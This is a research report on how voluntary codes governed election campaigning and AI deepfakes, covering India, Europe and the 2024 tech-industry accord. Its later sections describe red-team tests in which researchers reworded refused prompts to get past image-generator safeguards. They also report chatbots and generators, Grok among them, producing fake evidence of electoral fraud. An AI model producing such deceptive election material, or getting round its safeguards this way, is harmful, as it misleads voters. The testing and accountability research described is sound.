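The Election Commission of India's mildest tool is a notice asking a politician or party to explain their conduct. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the Commission, it can issue a warning or a censure, which is a public reprimand. In 2024, for example, it warned Supriya Shrinate, who ran social media for the opposition Congress party, to be careful in her public remarks for the rest of the campaign.

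A temporary campaign ban hurts more, because a politician can't get the lost days back. The Election Commission of India's *Commission's second Suo motu report on two month's enforcement of MCC* (2024) describes how the Commission barred the president of BRS, a regional party, from rallies, public meetings and interviews for 48 hours. In 2024 the Commission also removed the police chiefs of West Bengal and Andhra Pradesh and, in six states, senior aides who both served the chief minister and ran home or general administration departments. A governing party could otherwise use the police and the civil service against its rivals. On paper the Commission can also withdraw a party's official recognition, but none of the actions it reported in April and May 2024 went that far.

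Some breaches of the code are also crimes. The Commission's reports for 2024 list police cases over threats to voters, canvassing within 100 metres of a polling station, and insults covered by a law that protects disadvantaged castes and tribes. The Commission also warned parties that collecting voters' details for promised benefits, under the guise of surveys, was bribery under the Representation of the People Act. A criminal case can lead to a much heavier penalty than a censure, but it will rarely finish before polling day.

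### The 2019 election: bans for some

On 9 April 2019, Yogi Adityanath told a rally that if his opponents had Ali, his party had Bajrangbali. Ali is revered in Islam, and Bajrangbali is another name for the Hindu god Hanuman. Adityanath was chief minister of Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, and belonged to the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which governed the country under Narendra Modi. On 15 April, six days after the speech, the Election Commission barred him from campaigning for 72 hours, according to Firstpost's *EC bars Yogi Adityanath from campaigning for 72 hours*.

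The Commission banned three other politicians on the same day. Azam Khan of the Samajwadi Party also got 72 hours, while Mayawati, who led the Bahujan Samaj Party, and Maneka Gandhi, a BJP minister in the national government, got 48 hours each. The bans began the next morning. According to the journalists Mohan and Aryan, the Commission acted only hours after the Supreme Court had criticised it. A code without legal force therefore worked quickly in this case, but under pressure from a court.

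Two of the four banned politicians belonged to the ruling BJP, so the Commission was not simply protecting the party. Critics accused the Commission of unfairness in its treatment of the party's top two leaders, Modi and party president Amit Shah. ISAS (2019), a South Asian studies institute in Singapore, noted that the Commission was slow to decide complaints against them and that the Supreme Court had to prompt it to act on these too.

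The Commission eventually cleared six of Modi's speeches. One of its three members, Ashok Lavasa, disagreed about four of them and about a speech by Shah (The Hindu, *EC's clean chit to PM came amid dissent*, 2019). The chief election commissioner, Sunil Arora, denied bias and told an interviewer that the Commission had decided the cases on their merits, using certified transcripts and reports from local officials (BloombergQuint, *CEC rejects charges of bias*).

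The public couldn't check this, because the Commission kept Lavasa's reasons secret. It argued that his notes drew on reports from field officers, who could be endangered if the notes were published. India's information tribunal upheld the refusal, according to The Leaflet. A split vote doesn't prove bias, since honest commissioners may read a speech differently. But a body that has little except its reputation to enforce a code with needs to give reasons for its decisions, especially when it clears the most powerful person it oversees.

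### The 2024 election: a letter for the prime minister

In 2024 the Commission published its enforcement figures for the first time. By 16 April it had received about 200 complaints from parties and candidates and acted on 169. It had acted on 38 of the BJP's 51 complaints (75 per cent), 51 of the 59 from Congress (86 per cent) and 80 of the 90 from other parties (89 per cent). By 14 May it had dealt with 400 of about 425 complaints.

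These numbers don't look like favouritism towards the BJP, but they are grouped by who complained, not by who was accused. The May total includes complaints that the Commission closed as well as those it upheld, and a complaint about a local official counts the same as one about the prime minister. The few complaints still open in May included some that accused leading BJP and Congress speakers of making divisive statements about religion, caste and language.

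One of these concerned a speech Modi gave in Rajasthan on 21 April, two days after voting began. Congress objected to this and other speeches, including claims that the party would take Hindus' property and give it to "those with more children". DW reported that the Commission took four days to issue a notice, and DW called the response slow and muted. JURIST's *India election commission issues notice to two largest political parties* (2024) reports that the Commission issued a notice to Congress on the same day over speeches by its leaders, including Rahul Gandhi.

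The Commission sent the notices to the party presidents. It had changed its practice in March 2024, arguing that parties were responsible for restraining their main speakers. The change meant that the prime minister didn't have to answer for his own words, though the Commission may have been right that a party has more control over its campaign than the Commission could gain by reprimanding one speaker.

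On 22 May, 31 days after the speech, the Commission rejected the BJP's defence and told the party's president to make sure its speakers stopped campaigning along religious lines. It did not name Modi or ban anyone, and by then five of the seven rounds of voting were over. The Commission also found that the BJP's leading speakers had kept breaking the code after the April notice, according to The Wire's *Without Naming Modi, EC Tells BJP Star Campaigners to Stay Away*. This is fairly direct evidence that the notice had little effect.

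The Commission also wrote to Congress. It objected to claims that the BJP would abolish the constitution. It also objected to Gandhi's remarks about a military recruitment scheme, because the code bars parties from using the armed forces in campaigns. The Commission said it treated all parties alike. Its critics might reply that criticising a government policy is a different kind of offence from stirring up hostility to a religious minority, and that the Commission made them look equivalent by sending both parties similar letters.

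The code forbids appeals to "communal feelings" for votes. Human Rights Watch's *India* (2024) examined all 173 campaign speeches Modi gave after the code took effect and found what it judged to be Islamophobic remarks in at least 110, or about 64 per cent. Modi has rejected allegations of anti-Muslim bias. The count reflects an advocacy group's judgement and not the Commission's, but even if Human Rights Watch misread half of those speeches, more than 50 would still contain such remarks.

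The Commission was much quicker with ordinary violations. By 14 May, citizens had sent 422,432 complaints through its app and website. It says it acted on 99.9 per cent of them and resolved almost nine in ten in an average of less than 100 minutes. It credits the app with a substantial fall in illegal hoardings, defaced property and late-night campaigning. The Commission is reporting on its own work and makes no comparison to an election without the app. It is plausible that people take down an illegal poster when an official turns up within two hours, but that remedy does not work for a prime minister's speech.

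### Deepfakes under the Indian code

The Commission applied the code to deepfakes during the 2024 campaign. On 6 May, it told parties not to publish deepfake audio or video (Election Commission of India, *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms*, 2024). If parties learned of such content on their accounts, they had to remove it within three hours and warn the person responsible. The Commission based these directions on the code and on existing laws about information technology, crime and elections.

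Three hours suits a campaign much better than 31 days. But the three hours start only when somebody notifies the party, and removing the video doesn't undo its effect on people who have already seen it. The instructions also came after two rounds of voting.

In October 2025 the Commission went further and told parties and candidates to label AI-generated or AI-altered material, according to Storyboard18's *ECI cracks down on Deepfakes, mandates labeling of AI generated election campaign* (2025). The April and May 2026 elections in Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and Puducherry were the first major test of these instructions and new government rules on synthetic media, according to Indiastat. The Statesman's *ECI tightens digital poll oversight, cracks down on misleading AI content* lists approved labels such as "AI-Generated" and "Synthetic Content", and reports that parties also had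 to disclose the source. The chief election commissioner promised that officials in every state would order removals and open police cases where necessary, according to Telangana Today's *EC warns against AI deepfakes while announcing Assembly poll dates* (2026).

LatestLY's *Assembly Elections 2026* (2026) reported that authorities had removed 11,000 illegal posts in the five weeks to 19 April. The total is not limited to AI content or to posts by parties, and we can't calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many illegal posts stayed up. It is also weaker evidence about voluntary codes than the earlier cases, because by 2026 the Commission was relying heavily on binding rules.

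### The European Parliament election of 2024

The European parties had no such commission to answer to. They negotiated the 14 commitments in the *Code of Conduct for the 2024 European Parliament Elections* (International IDEA, 2024) with the European Commission and International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy. International IDEA had presented the negotiators with a 2021 Dutch code on online political advertising, according to its *Driving ethical campaign standards for 2024 European elections*.

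Signatories promised not to produce or spread content that deceptively altered or faked candidates or officials, with or without AI. They could use AI-generated content only if they clearly labelled it. The code encouraged watermarks and called for parties to publish any use of AI in distributing their advertisements. Parties also promised to remove content that broke the code, cooperate with independent observers and hold a review after the election. They promised only to "consider" training staff or giving citizens a way to report misuse.

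The labelling rule is unusually precise for a voluntary code, since anyone can see whether a picture carries a label. But the code appointed no one to rule on breaches and set no penalty. The European Commission's *Vice-President Jourová hosts signing ceremony* (2024) described the code as a checklist that parties, the media and citizens could use to monitor the campaign.

International IDEA lists ten European parties as signatories. These are federations of national parties, such as the centre-right European People's Party and the Party of European Socialists. It also lists seven national parties, from Denmark, Finland, Germany, Ireland and Sweden, but none from France.

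Sources disagree on whether Identity and Democracy, the far-right federation to which France's Rassemblement National and Italy's Lega belonged, signed the code. International IDEA lists it as a signatory, but ANSA (2024) reported the day after the ceremony that it would not adhere to the code, and Agence Europe's *Code of conduct for elections* (2024) reported only eight signatories. International IDEA's list is the better evidence because International IDEA ran the code, and the federation may have signed late.

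If Identity and Democracy did sign, it kept the labelling promise badly. DFRLab, a research unit of the Atlantic Council think tank, found AI images in dozens of the party's posts, showing migrants "invading" Europe or politicians in an unflattering light, but a label on only one post (*Far-right parties employed generative AI ahead of European Parliament elections*, 2024). Some of the posts dated from autumn 2023, months before the code existed, so publishing them could not have breached it. Leaving them up without a label after signing is harder to excuse, because signatories promised to remove offending content.

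Matteo Salvini, the Lega's leader and Italy's deputy prime minister, posted AI images between 22 May and 4 June. One, of a pregnant man, drew 612,000 views. Neither the Lega nor Rassemblement National appears among the national signatories, so they broke a promise only if a federation's signature binds its members. The code's wording suggests that it doesn't. The text refers to "member parties signing up to it" and includes a request that signatories encourage their members to join or observe the commitments.

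### What AI Forensics found in France

The non-profit group AI Forensics studied French parties more systematically. *Artificial Elections* (Romano, Schueler and colleagues, 2024) covers the period from 1 May to 28 June 2024, which included the European election and most of the campaign for the French parliament. The researchers searched the websites and official social media accounts of 38 parties and coalitions for images that AI had created or altered.

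Three researchers judged suspicious images independently and discussed the borderline cases. The team then ran the images through two verification tools and a reverse image search, and counted a post only if every check supported their suspicion. This probably made them miss some AI images. They also focused on still images, so the study provides little evidence about video or text.

They found 51 posts, containing 25 different images, from five parties. Reconquête, a far-right party, published 33 of them by putting out 11 each on Facebook, Instagram and X. Les Patriotes, which wants France to leave the EU, had nine, Rassemblement National had seven, and two smaller parties had one each. Not one of the 51 carried a label from the party or the platform. (What the platforms had promised under the 2024 elections accord is a separate matter.)

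The posts were at odds with the European code's standard, as Romano and colleagues say, but no French party had signed the code in its own name. The result therefore shows how parties behaved outside the code. The other 33 parties and coalitions had not signed either, and the researchers found no AI images from them. Some belonged to European federations that had signed, but most may have had no use for such images.

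The posts varied in how deceptive they were. Some images showed Emmanuel Macron or Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and blamed them for an energy or immigration crisis. Others showed angry farmers. Les Patriotes mostly reposted pictures that its supporters had made. Voters would probably recognize that some of these pictures were not photographs. It is hard to tell what effect they had on the election (Euronews, 2024).

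The Kofi Annan Foundation's *The GenAI Factor at the Ballot Box* (2024) examined the whole European election and concluded that voluntary agreements by parties and platforms "have not prevented the sharing of political deepfakes", according to ANSA's *EP poll not deepfake armageddon some media predicted* (2024). Nobody has measured how many deepfakes would have been shared without those agreements.

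AI Forensics' *Artificial Elections 2.0* (2026) found that French parties increasingly used AI in place of human-made campaign material in the municipal elections of March 2026. Most of the AI material they uploaded still carried no visible label, even when the file contained an AI watermark. The heaviest users were Reconquête and Renaissance, Macron's centrist party, which had no detected AI images in 2024. The 2024 code had covered only that year's European election. The later study also looked at a different set of parties, so comparing it with the earlier one can't show exactly how much labelling changed.

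### Switzerland, Germany and the Netherlands

The evidence from three other countries is limited to particular incidents and accusations. Nobody has counted the parties' AI content there the way AI Forensics did in France.

Before the Swiss federal election of October 2023, several parties pledged to be open about using AI and not to use it to attack their opponents. The right-wing Swiss People's Party, the largest in the country, did not join them. One of its members of parliament, Andreas Glarner, then posted the campaign's best-known deepfake, a video in which the Green politician Sibel Arslan appeared to support his party. Glarner had broken no pledge, but a court in Basel ordered him under ordinary law to take the video down.

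Germany's main centrist parties signed a fairness agreement on respectful campaigning and the use of AI before the federal election of February 2025. The far-right Alternative for Germany was not part of it, although it had already used synthetic images in its campaigns, as Romano and colleagues note. There is no neutral count of breaches by the parties that signed, and rivals' accusations during a campaign are weak evidence on their own because rivals have a motive to make them.

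In the Netherlands, two members of parliament from Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom ran a Facebook page that spread AI-generated images of Frans Timmermans, the leader of the main left-wing alliance. Some showed him under arrest. In the last days before the election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch press revealed who ran the page. Wilders apologised, and Timmermans's party went to the police.

The Dutch code of 2021 dealt with the transparency of online advertising at that year's election, and the European code applied only to the European election of 2024, so neither covered these images. The case still shows how a party's members can evade scrutiny from rival parties, because the public could see the images but for a time did not know who was responsible for them.

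### Who judged, how fast, and at what cost

| Case | Who judged | How fast | Cost to the offender |
|---|---|---|---|
| India 2019, Adityanath's speech | Election Commission, under pressure from the Supreme Court | 6 days | 72-hour campaign ban |
| India 2024, Modi's speech | Election Commission | 4 days to a notice, 31 days to a decision | A letter to his party that did not name him |
| India 2024, complaints from citizens | Election officials | Under 100 minutes on average for most | Mostly removal of the material |
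| European Parliament 2024, Identity and Democracy | Outside researchers | 2 days after the vote | Bad publicity; no known penalty |
| Switzerland 2023, Glarner's deepfake | A civil court; no pledge applied | Before the vote | An order to remove the video |
| Netherlands 2025, images of Timmermans | Press and public; neither earlier code applied | Days before the vote | Public embarrassment and a complaint to the police |

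Fast penalties depended on a public body with some authority of its own. India's Commission gets that authority from the constitution, so it can do things that a checklist for journalists could not. Officials must obey the Commission during an election, even though no statute backs the code. Without the Commission, the code would look much more like the European one.

Even so, the Commission was most cautious with the most powerful politician, the prime minister. A 72-hour ban on Adityanath made him miss rallies but was unlikely to destabilise the national government. Banning the prime minister in the middle of an election would have caused a constitutional controversy, and his party would have accused the Commission of taking sides. The Commission may have been cautious partly because it reasonably feared deciding the election itself. Whatever its motive, a leading politician could expect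 a lower penalty than a less important one for a similar offence, as the model predicts when power lowers L.

The parties most inclined to use AI for attacks had the least reason to sign. In Switzerland and Germany they did not sign, while Identity and Democracy seems to have signed and lost little by ignoring the labelling rule. An anti-establishment party may even gain from criticism by the European Commission or a research group, because its voters distrust both. L could then be close to zero or negative, in which case better monitoring would not help.

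## What did technology companies do under the 2024 accord on AI and elections?

The companies that signed the 2024 elections accord included makers of the software that generates deepfakes and operators of the sites that spread them. Political parties can promise not to publish deepfakes, but they don't build that software or run those sites. The companies signed the accord a few weeks after robocalls faking Joe Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. A New Orleans street magician had made the audio in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* (2024).

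The companies had good reason to promise something. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the evidence on AI and elections, cites a survey of eight countries in which 84 per cent of people were concerned about AI-generated fakes. Signing the accord brought the companies immediate praise, and any drawbacks would come later.

### The eight promises

The text published by the Munich Security Conference contains eight commitments. Most of them come with a qualification or a list of optional examples.

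| What the companies promised | How the text qualifies it |
|---|---|
| Develop technology, such as watermarks, to reduce the risk from election deepfakes | "Working toward" machine-readable labels, "as appropriate" |
| Assess their AI models for the risk | No qualification |
| Detect deepfakes on their platforms | "Seeking to"; "this might include" |
| Deal with the deepfakes they detect | "Seeking to appropriately address" |
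| Share good practice and tools with other companies | "Exploring pathways" to share tools |
| Tell the public what they are doing | "For instance" |
| Consult civil society groups and academics | "Continuing to engage" |
| Help the public recognise deepfakes | "Supporting efforts" |

The accord also lists seven broad goals. The first is "researching, investing in, and/or deploying reasonable precautions" against the creation of election deepfakes. Because of the "and/or", a company could meet this goal by funding research into safeguards without ever using any of them. The promise to detect deepfakes lists several sensible measures, such as letting users report suspicious content, but introduces them with "this might include", so a platform could ignore all of them without breaking the promise.

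The firmest commitment is to assess models, but its stated purpose is only to understand the risks better and improve the company's controls. A company that finds its model dangerous doesn't have to publish the result or delay the model's release.

Some of this caution was reasonable. No company could honestly promise to catch every deepfake, and the accord states that no technical solution is complete. It also calls on platforms to protect satire and artistic expression, which a strict duty to remove fakes might endanger. But the companies could have made precise promises about things they controlled, such as publishing the number of election deepfakes they removed or answering complaints within a fixed time. The Election Commission of India set a three-hour limit for political parties that same spring.

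The accord also leaves out deceptive text. Its definition of deceptive content covers only audio, video and images that fake the words or actions of candidates, election officials and other important participants, or that mislead people about when, where and how to vote. It doesn't apply if a chatbot tells a voter in writing to go to the wrong polling station.

In January 2024, researchers and election officials tested five AI models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI on questions about voting. The models sometimes sent voters to polling places that didn't exist, according to PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*. All the companies except Mistral signed the accord the following month.

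Twenty companies signed in February, six more had joined by May, and the total eventually reached 27. The list kept by the Munich Security Conference includes AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI, and social platforms such as Meta, Snap, TikTok and X. It also includes companies with a smaller role in the problem, such as the chip designer Arm. Midjourney, which ran one of the most popular image generators, is missing. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, is also missing, although Elon Musk controlled both xAI and X.

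### Asking the companies for an account

Three months after the signing, Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said it was time for the companies to "show us the beef", according to CyberScoop's *AI companies promise to protect our elections* (2024). On 14 May he wrote to ask the signatories what they had done. The American election was less than six months away, according to his press release, carried in Falls Church News-Press' *Sen Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through on Commitments* (2024).

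The companies had three opportunities to report. The first was Warner's letter, and the second was the accord's own website, which posted progress updates in September. The third came in December, when the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, wrote to all 27 signatories. The center assessed the answers in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025).

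The researchers compared each report with the eight commitments and rated each commitment as met, partly met, or not met. They left out commitments that didn't apply to a company, so Arm didn't get a lower score for having no policy on deepfakes in social media posts. For the overall score, they used a company's best rating on each commitment across the three opportunities.

Senator Warner got some information from 85 per cent of the companies. Fewer than half published an update on the accord's website, and only 12 of the 27 replied to the Brennan Center. Across these three opportunities to report, the companies addressed an average of 66.4 per cent of the commitments. Even in their replies to Warner, which could be as long as they liked, they covered only 75 per cent. Six companies took all three opportunities: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

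The difference in response rates fits the Calder model, since a company has more to lose by ignoring a senator than by ignoring a website or a research institute. But Warner asked before the election, when the subject was getting more attention, so his office may not explain the whole difference.

### What the ratings measured

The 66.4 per cent is the share of commitments that companies wrote about, which may differ from the share they kept. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) assumed that every claim was true and didn't check any against outside information, according to its methods appendix. A company that exaggerated could therefore earn the top rating.

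A company that did the work but didn't report it would get the lowest rating, "not met", because that rating also covered cases where the company gave no information. Companies that had sent no report received 65.5 per cent of the "not met" ratings. The rest were for commitments that a company's report had skipped. Anthropic, for example, told Warner about seven commitments but left out public education. It may have done nothing to educate the public, or only forgotten to mention it.

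Google received two ratings for the same commitment. Its September update mentioned support for media literacy in general terms, and the researchers rated the commitment partly met. Its reply to Warner described information panels for voters and a €25 million contribution to media literacy and fact-checking, and the researchers rated it met. The ratings differed mainly because the reply gave more detail, not because Google had acted differently.

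One of the accord's eight commitments was to be transparent with the public, so a company that published nothing about its work on election deepfakes would have broken that promise, whatever it did in private. For the other seven, the study is mainly evidence of what companies reported rather than what they did. The Brennan Center recommended that signatories of any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits, supervised by outside experts.

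### A strong report and a weak one

The AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024) collects the September statements of 14 companies, slightly more than half of the signatories, so the Brennan Center seems to have counted differently. X is not among the 14.

Microsoft's statement is one of the best. It reported more than 150 training sessions in 23 countries, with over 4,700 participants from political organisations. The company had also opened a portal where candidates and election officials could report deepfakes of themselves, and had begun attaching provenance data, a hidden record of where a file came from and how it was edited, to AI images. Many of the signatories use a common standard for this data, called C2PA after the coalition that maintains it.

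An auditor could check most of these claims, but they mainly describe Microsoft's efforts rather than the results. The statement gives no figure for how many people used the portal, how quickly Microsoft responded, or how many deceptive images its own tools had produced.

LG AI Research, part of the Korean electronics group, offered much weaker evidence. Its main example was ChatEXAONE, a chatbot launched in August 2024 to make LG's employees more productive. LG argued that the chatbot supported the accord because it cited its sources. But the accord explicitly excludes products meant mainly for businesses, and an office assistant has little to do with election deepfakes. LG also described its courses on AI for young people, which were more relevant. Even so, LG was one of the six companies that answered every request, so a high response rate is little indication of the quality of the answers.

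The Brennan Center asked companies about the elections accord and the 2023 White House commitments in the same email. Amazon (2025) replied with several paragraphs about security, testing and watermarks that never mentioned elections, and it seems to have written mostly about the White House commitments. Google's reply listed its signing of the elections accord, a new promise, among the evidence that it had kept its White House commitments.

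In their September statements, several companies reported measures they had taken before they signed the accord. Meta had required political advertisers to disclose their use of AI since January 2024, and in 2023 TikTok had given users a tool for labelling AI content. These measures count as compliance but are weak evidence that the accord changed what the companies did.

In April 2024, GitHub, a site where programmers share code, changed its rules to deal with software built to create disinformation, and linked the change to the accord. TikTok began reading C2PA data in May, and LinkedIn started labelling images that carried it. GitHub's rule change is probably the best candidate for a real effect of the accord, because it came soon after the signing and GitHub isn't an obvious target of public anger about deepfakes, though the evidence for the link is GitHub's own statement.

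### Testing the image generators

Outsiders could check one part of the companies' conduct without permission by trying to make election deepfakes with their tools. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, wrote 40 prompts about the American presidential election and tried them on four image generators. Half were for compromising pictures of Biden or Trump, such as Trump in a jail cell, and the rest were for apparent evidence of electoral fraud or intimidation, such as ballots in a dumpster.

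If a tool refused a prompt, the testers reworded it to get around the safeguards, for instance by describing a candidate instead of naming him. They counted a test as a failure if it produced an image that was both realistic and misleading, which happened in 41 per cent of the 160 tests.

| Image generator | Did its maker sign the accord? | Failures, all prompts | Failures, voting | Failures, candidates |
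|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus | Yes (OpenAI) | 28% | 55% | 0% |
| DreamStudio | Yes (Stability AI) | 35% | 40% | 30% |
| Image Creator | Yes (Microsoft) | 38% | 75% | 0% |
| Midjourney | No | 65% | 65% | 65% |

The three signatories' tools failed about a third of the time and Midjourney's about two-thirds. This difference should not be credited to the accord, because the group published its results in March 2024, only weeks after the signing, and OpenAI had already announced its election policies in January. The companies with stricter tools may have been more willing to sign. DreamStudio's result also overstates its safeguards, because the tool rarely refused a prompt but often produced pictures with obvious mistakes.

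The failures also show how much the accord's definition left out. OpenAI's and Microsoft's tools blocked every picture of a candidate, the kind of fake the accord describes most clearly, but did badly at blocking pictures of electoral fraud. The accord may not cover a fake photograph of ballots in a dumpster at all, because the picture shows no candidate or official and doesn't mislead anyone about how to vote. A signatory could therefore comply with the accord while its tools produce fake evidence of a stolen election.

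In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) ran a better test of the accord by following the same tools over time. They used an AI model to turn 200 news headlines about eight American politicians into 400 prompts for photographs. Every week from 4 August to 30 November 2024, they sent all 400 prompts to OpenAI, Stability AI and StarryAI, a smaller company that hadn't signed the accord.

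StarryAI blocked none of the 7,200 requests it received. OpenAI blocked 17 per cent and also rewrote prompts to remove politicians' names. For example, it changed a request for a picture of Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, to one for an unnamed male politician. Only 1 per cent of the rewritten prompts still contained a politician's name, so OpenAI took many more precautions than its blocking rate suggests.

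Stability AI blocked almost nothing until late October, more than eight months after it signed the accord and about two weeks before the election. Its blocking rate then jumped to roughly 64 per cent, 85 times the previous week's rate. For people on the two presidential tickets, it reached 96 per cent. The stricter blocking ended two weeks after the vote. Greene and colleagues found no clear change in the company's published policy that would explain it.

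Stability AI's behaviour shows that it could have blocked such pictures all along. The accord may have prompted it to act in October, or the company may have feared bad publicity just before the vote. If the accord was the reason, the company interpreted what was reasonable "through 2024" very narrowly, since more than 40 countries held elections that year.

A low blocking rate doesn't necessarily mean the companies breached the accord. Many of the headlines were innocent, and a picture of a politician giving a speech at a dinner deceives hardly anyone. The researchers also used the companies' developer interfaces, which Stability AI might argue are business products outside the accord. But the blocking was too erratic to look like a considered policy. Only three of the 400 prompts were blocked every week, one by OpenAI and two by Stability AI.

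### Deepfakes on X

X had promised to try to detect deepfakes and to address those it found. It relied heavily on Community Notes, which lets users add fact-checks below other people's posts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found a note on one post of an AI image of Trump at a cookout, but not on earlier copies, one of which drew 369,500 views. X had said that notes would appear automatically on matching images. The posts dated from August 2023, so X knew or could have known about this weakness before it signed the accord.

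In its reply to Senator Warner, X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform". It didn't explain how they looked for deepfakes or what they did when they found one.

In July 2024, X's owner, Elon Musk, shared a video in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her qualifications for the presidency. The video's creator had labelled it a parody, but Musk's post left out the label. X's policy forbade synthetic media likely to deceive people, yet the post stayed up. X could reply that the accord called for protecting satire, and many viewers surely got the joke. But a label would have informed those who didn't without suppressing the satire, and the accord suggests giving people such context.

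Grok, the chatbot that X offered its users, exposed two other gaps. The accord did not cover text, and Grok's developer had not signed it. *Elon Musk's Grok Spreads False Election Information* (Clapman, 2024) reports that Grok falsely told people Harris could not take over as the Democratic candidate. In August 2024, Grok's new image generator also had weaker safeguards than its main rivals, Michigan Public (2024) reported. ChatGPT, for example, refused to make a picture of somebody stuffing a ballot drop box. X's own promises could apply to such a picture once it appeared in a public post on X, but the accord did not apply to the company that had built the image generator.

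### A quiet year for deepfakes

The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI disinformation changed the result of a major election in 2024, as many people had feared it would. According to PolitiFact, AI didn't drive two of the biggest false stories in the last weeks of the American campaign, including the claim that immigrants were eating people's pets.

The tests make it unlikely that the accord caused this. Anyone who wanted a fake picture of a candidate could get one from Midjourney or StarryAI, and until late October from Stability AI as well. If deepfakes had been an effective way to win elections, the signatories' restraint would not have stopped people from using them.

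The signatories did make deception less convenient. OpenAI reported rejecting more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates in the month before the American vote, a figure Greene and colleagues cite. Nobody knows how many of the users meant to deceive anyone, or how many went to another tool. The law may also have discouraged some people, since the political consultant behind the fake Biden calls faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges.

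In December 2024, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, published an analysis of 78 election deepfakes that *Wired* magazine had collected from around the world. In half of the cases they found no intent to deceive. They also concluded that people could have produced the deceptive content cheaply without AI, for example by editing a real video or hiring an actor. In their view, misinformation succeeds mainly because people want to believe it, so limiting the supply doesn't achieve much.

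If the study's conclusion is right, even perfect compliance with the accord would have had little effect on voters. This weakens one criticism of the companies, because their failure to keep the promise well may have done little harm if the problem was minor. But the sample includes only deepfakes that journalists noticed, so it probably misses fakes that circulated in private messages and those good enough to fool everyone. The study also describes the tools of 2024, which often made visible mistakes, especially in pictures containing writing.

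### After the accord expired

The commitments expired at the end of 2024, and the companies don't seem to have signed a successor for the November 2026 US midterms. In February 2025, the Munich Security Conference discussed the accord's future with 25 participants. By August 2026, Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center couldn't find the accord's website and knew of no recent reporting on the promises. He told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that a changed political environment had let many companies avoid accountability.

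Meta made one of the clearest changes. In September 2024, it described its "robust network of third-party fact checking partners", who also rated AI content, on the accord's website. In January 2025, the month after the commitments expired, it announced that it would end the programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users. This broke no promise. The election of a president hostile to fact-checkers is a more likely explanation for the change than the accord's expiry, because Meta had run the programme for years before signing.

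Instead of an accord, social media and AI companies received letters from Senator Mark Warner on 16 March 2026 asking them to act against deepfakes, according to his office's *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026). He thought voluntary promises were no longer enough, according to Biometric Update's *Senator presses tech platforms to crack down on deepfakes before midterms*. But in the letters he could only "strongly encourage" the companies to take the steps he listed, because a senator can't order them to.

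A Republican and a Democrat in the House wrote to seven AI companies on 13 May and gave them 30 days to explain how they would keep inaccurate election information from voters, MeriTalk reported. In June, a group of civil society organisations made its own appeal in Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026).

### The tests before the midterms

Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center tested how popular AI tools handled common falsehoods about American elections, such as claims of rigged voting machines and mass voting by non-citizens. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the experiments, which Ahmed helped to run.

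First, the researchers posed as people who believed the conspiracy theories, using the profiles and posts of real election deniers. All six chatbots disputed every theory, even under repeated questioning. But a third of the answers contained a factual error, a third had broken or misleading citations, and half had at least one of these problems. Some of the links were broken because the Trump administration had taken down the government pages.

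ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found much the same. No chatbot endorsed misleading claims more than 4 per cent of the time, although Meta's Muse Spark gave vague or hedged answers to 22 per cent of the claims and Google's Gemini to 18 per cent. The companies did best on written answers, which the 2024 accord did not cover.

They did much worse with images. The researchers asked chatbots for a hundred prompts that would produce fake evidence of electoral fraud. Most refused, but Grok wrote them and said that election disinformation wasn't on its list of disallowed activities. The researchers then tried such prompts on image generators, all of which produced convincing fakes, including a person pushing a stack of postal ballots into a drop box and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters.

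Some safeguards were easy to get around. One version of ChatGPT would make a fake memo from the Department of Homeland Security only with a mark showing it was fictional, and would not remove the mark. A faster version removed it at once. Runway, a video and image generator, replaced the ballots in one picture with ordinary letters, but Gemini put the ballots back when the researchers asked.

The chatbots were also bad at recognising AI images, including their own. The 2024 accord had encouraged companies to attach provenance data to images and to read the data other companies attached. A California law made attaching it compulsory in August 2026, but *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots still didn't look for it. Norden told Hendrix that Gemini was the only one that used the data and improved.

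In October, the researchers repeated the image tests on six generators. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reported in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* that only OpenAI had made real safety improvements. ChatGPT now answered prompts about electoral fraud with cartoons instead of realistic pictures, and its fast version no longer produced a convincing memo.

Two generators had become easier to use for deception. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures, although it kept an invisible one, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). Meta AI produced a fake executive order restricting postal voting, which it had refused to do in April, though it garbled some of the text. The other three generators had changed little.

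OpenAI's improvement may have been narrow. A week later, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that the company's new image generator had produced pictures supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80 per cent of tests. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the Brennan Center tested prompts about electoral fraud and NewsGuard tested prompts about candidates. But they show how much a company's record depends on which prompts the testers choose. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's 2024 tests, by contrast, OpenAI's tool blocked every prompt about candidates but failed on prompts about fraud.

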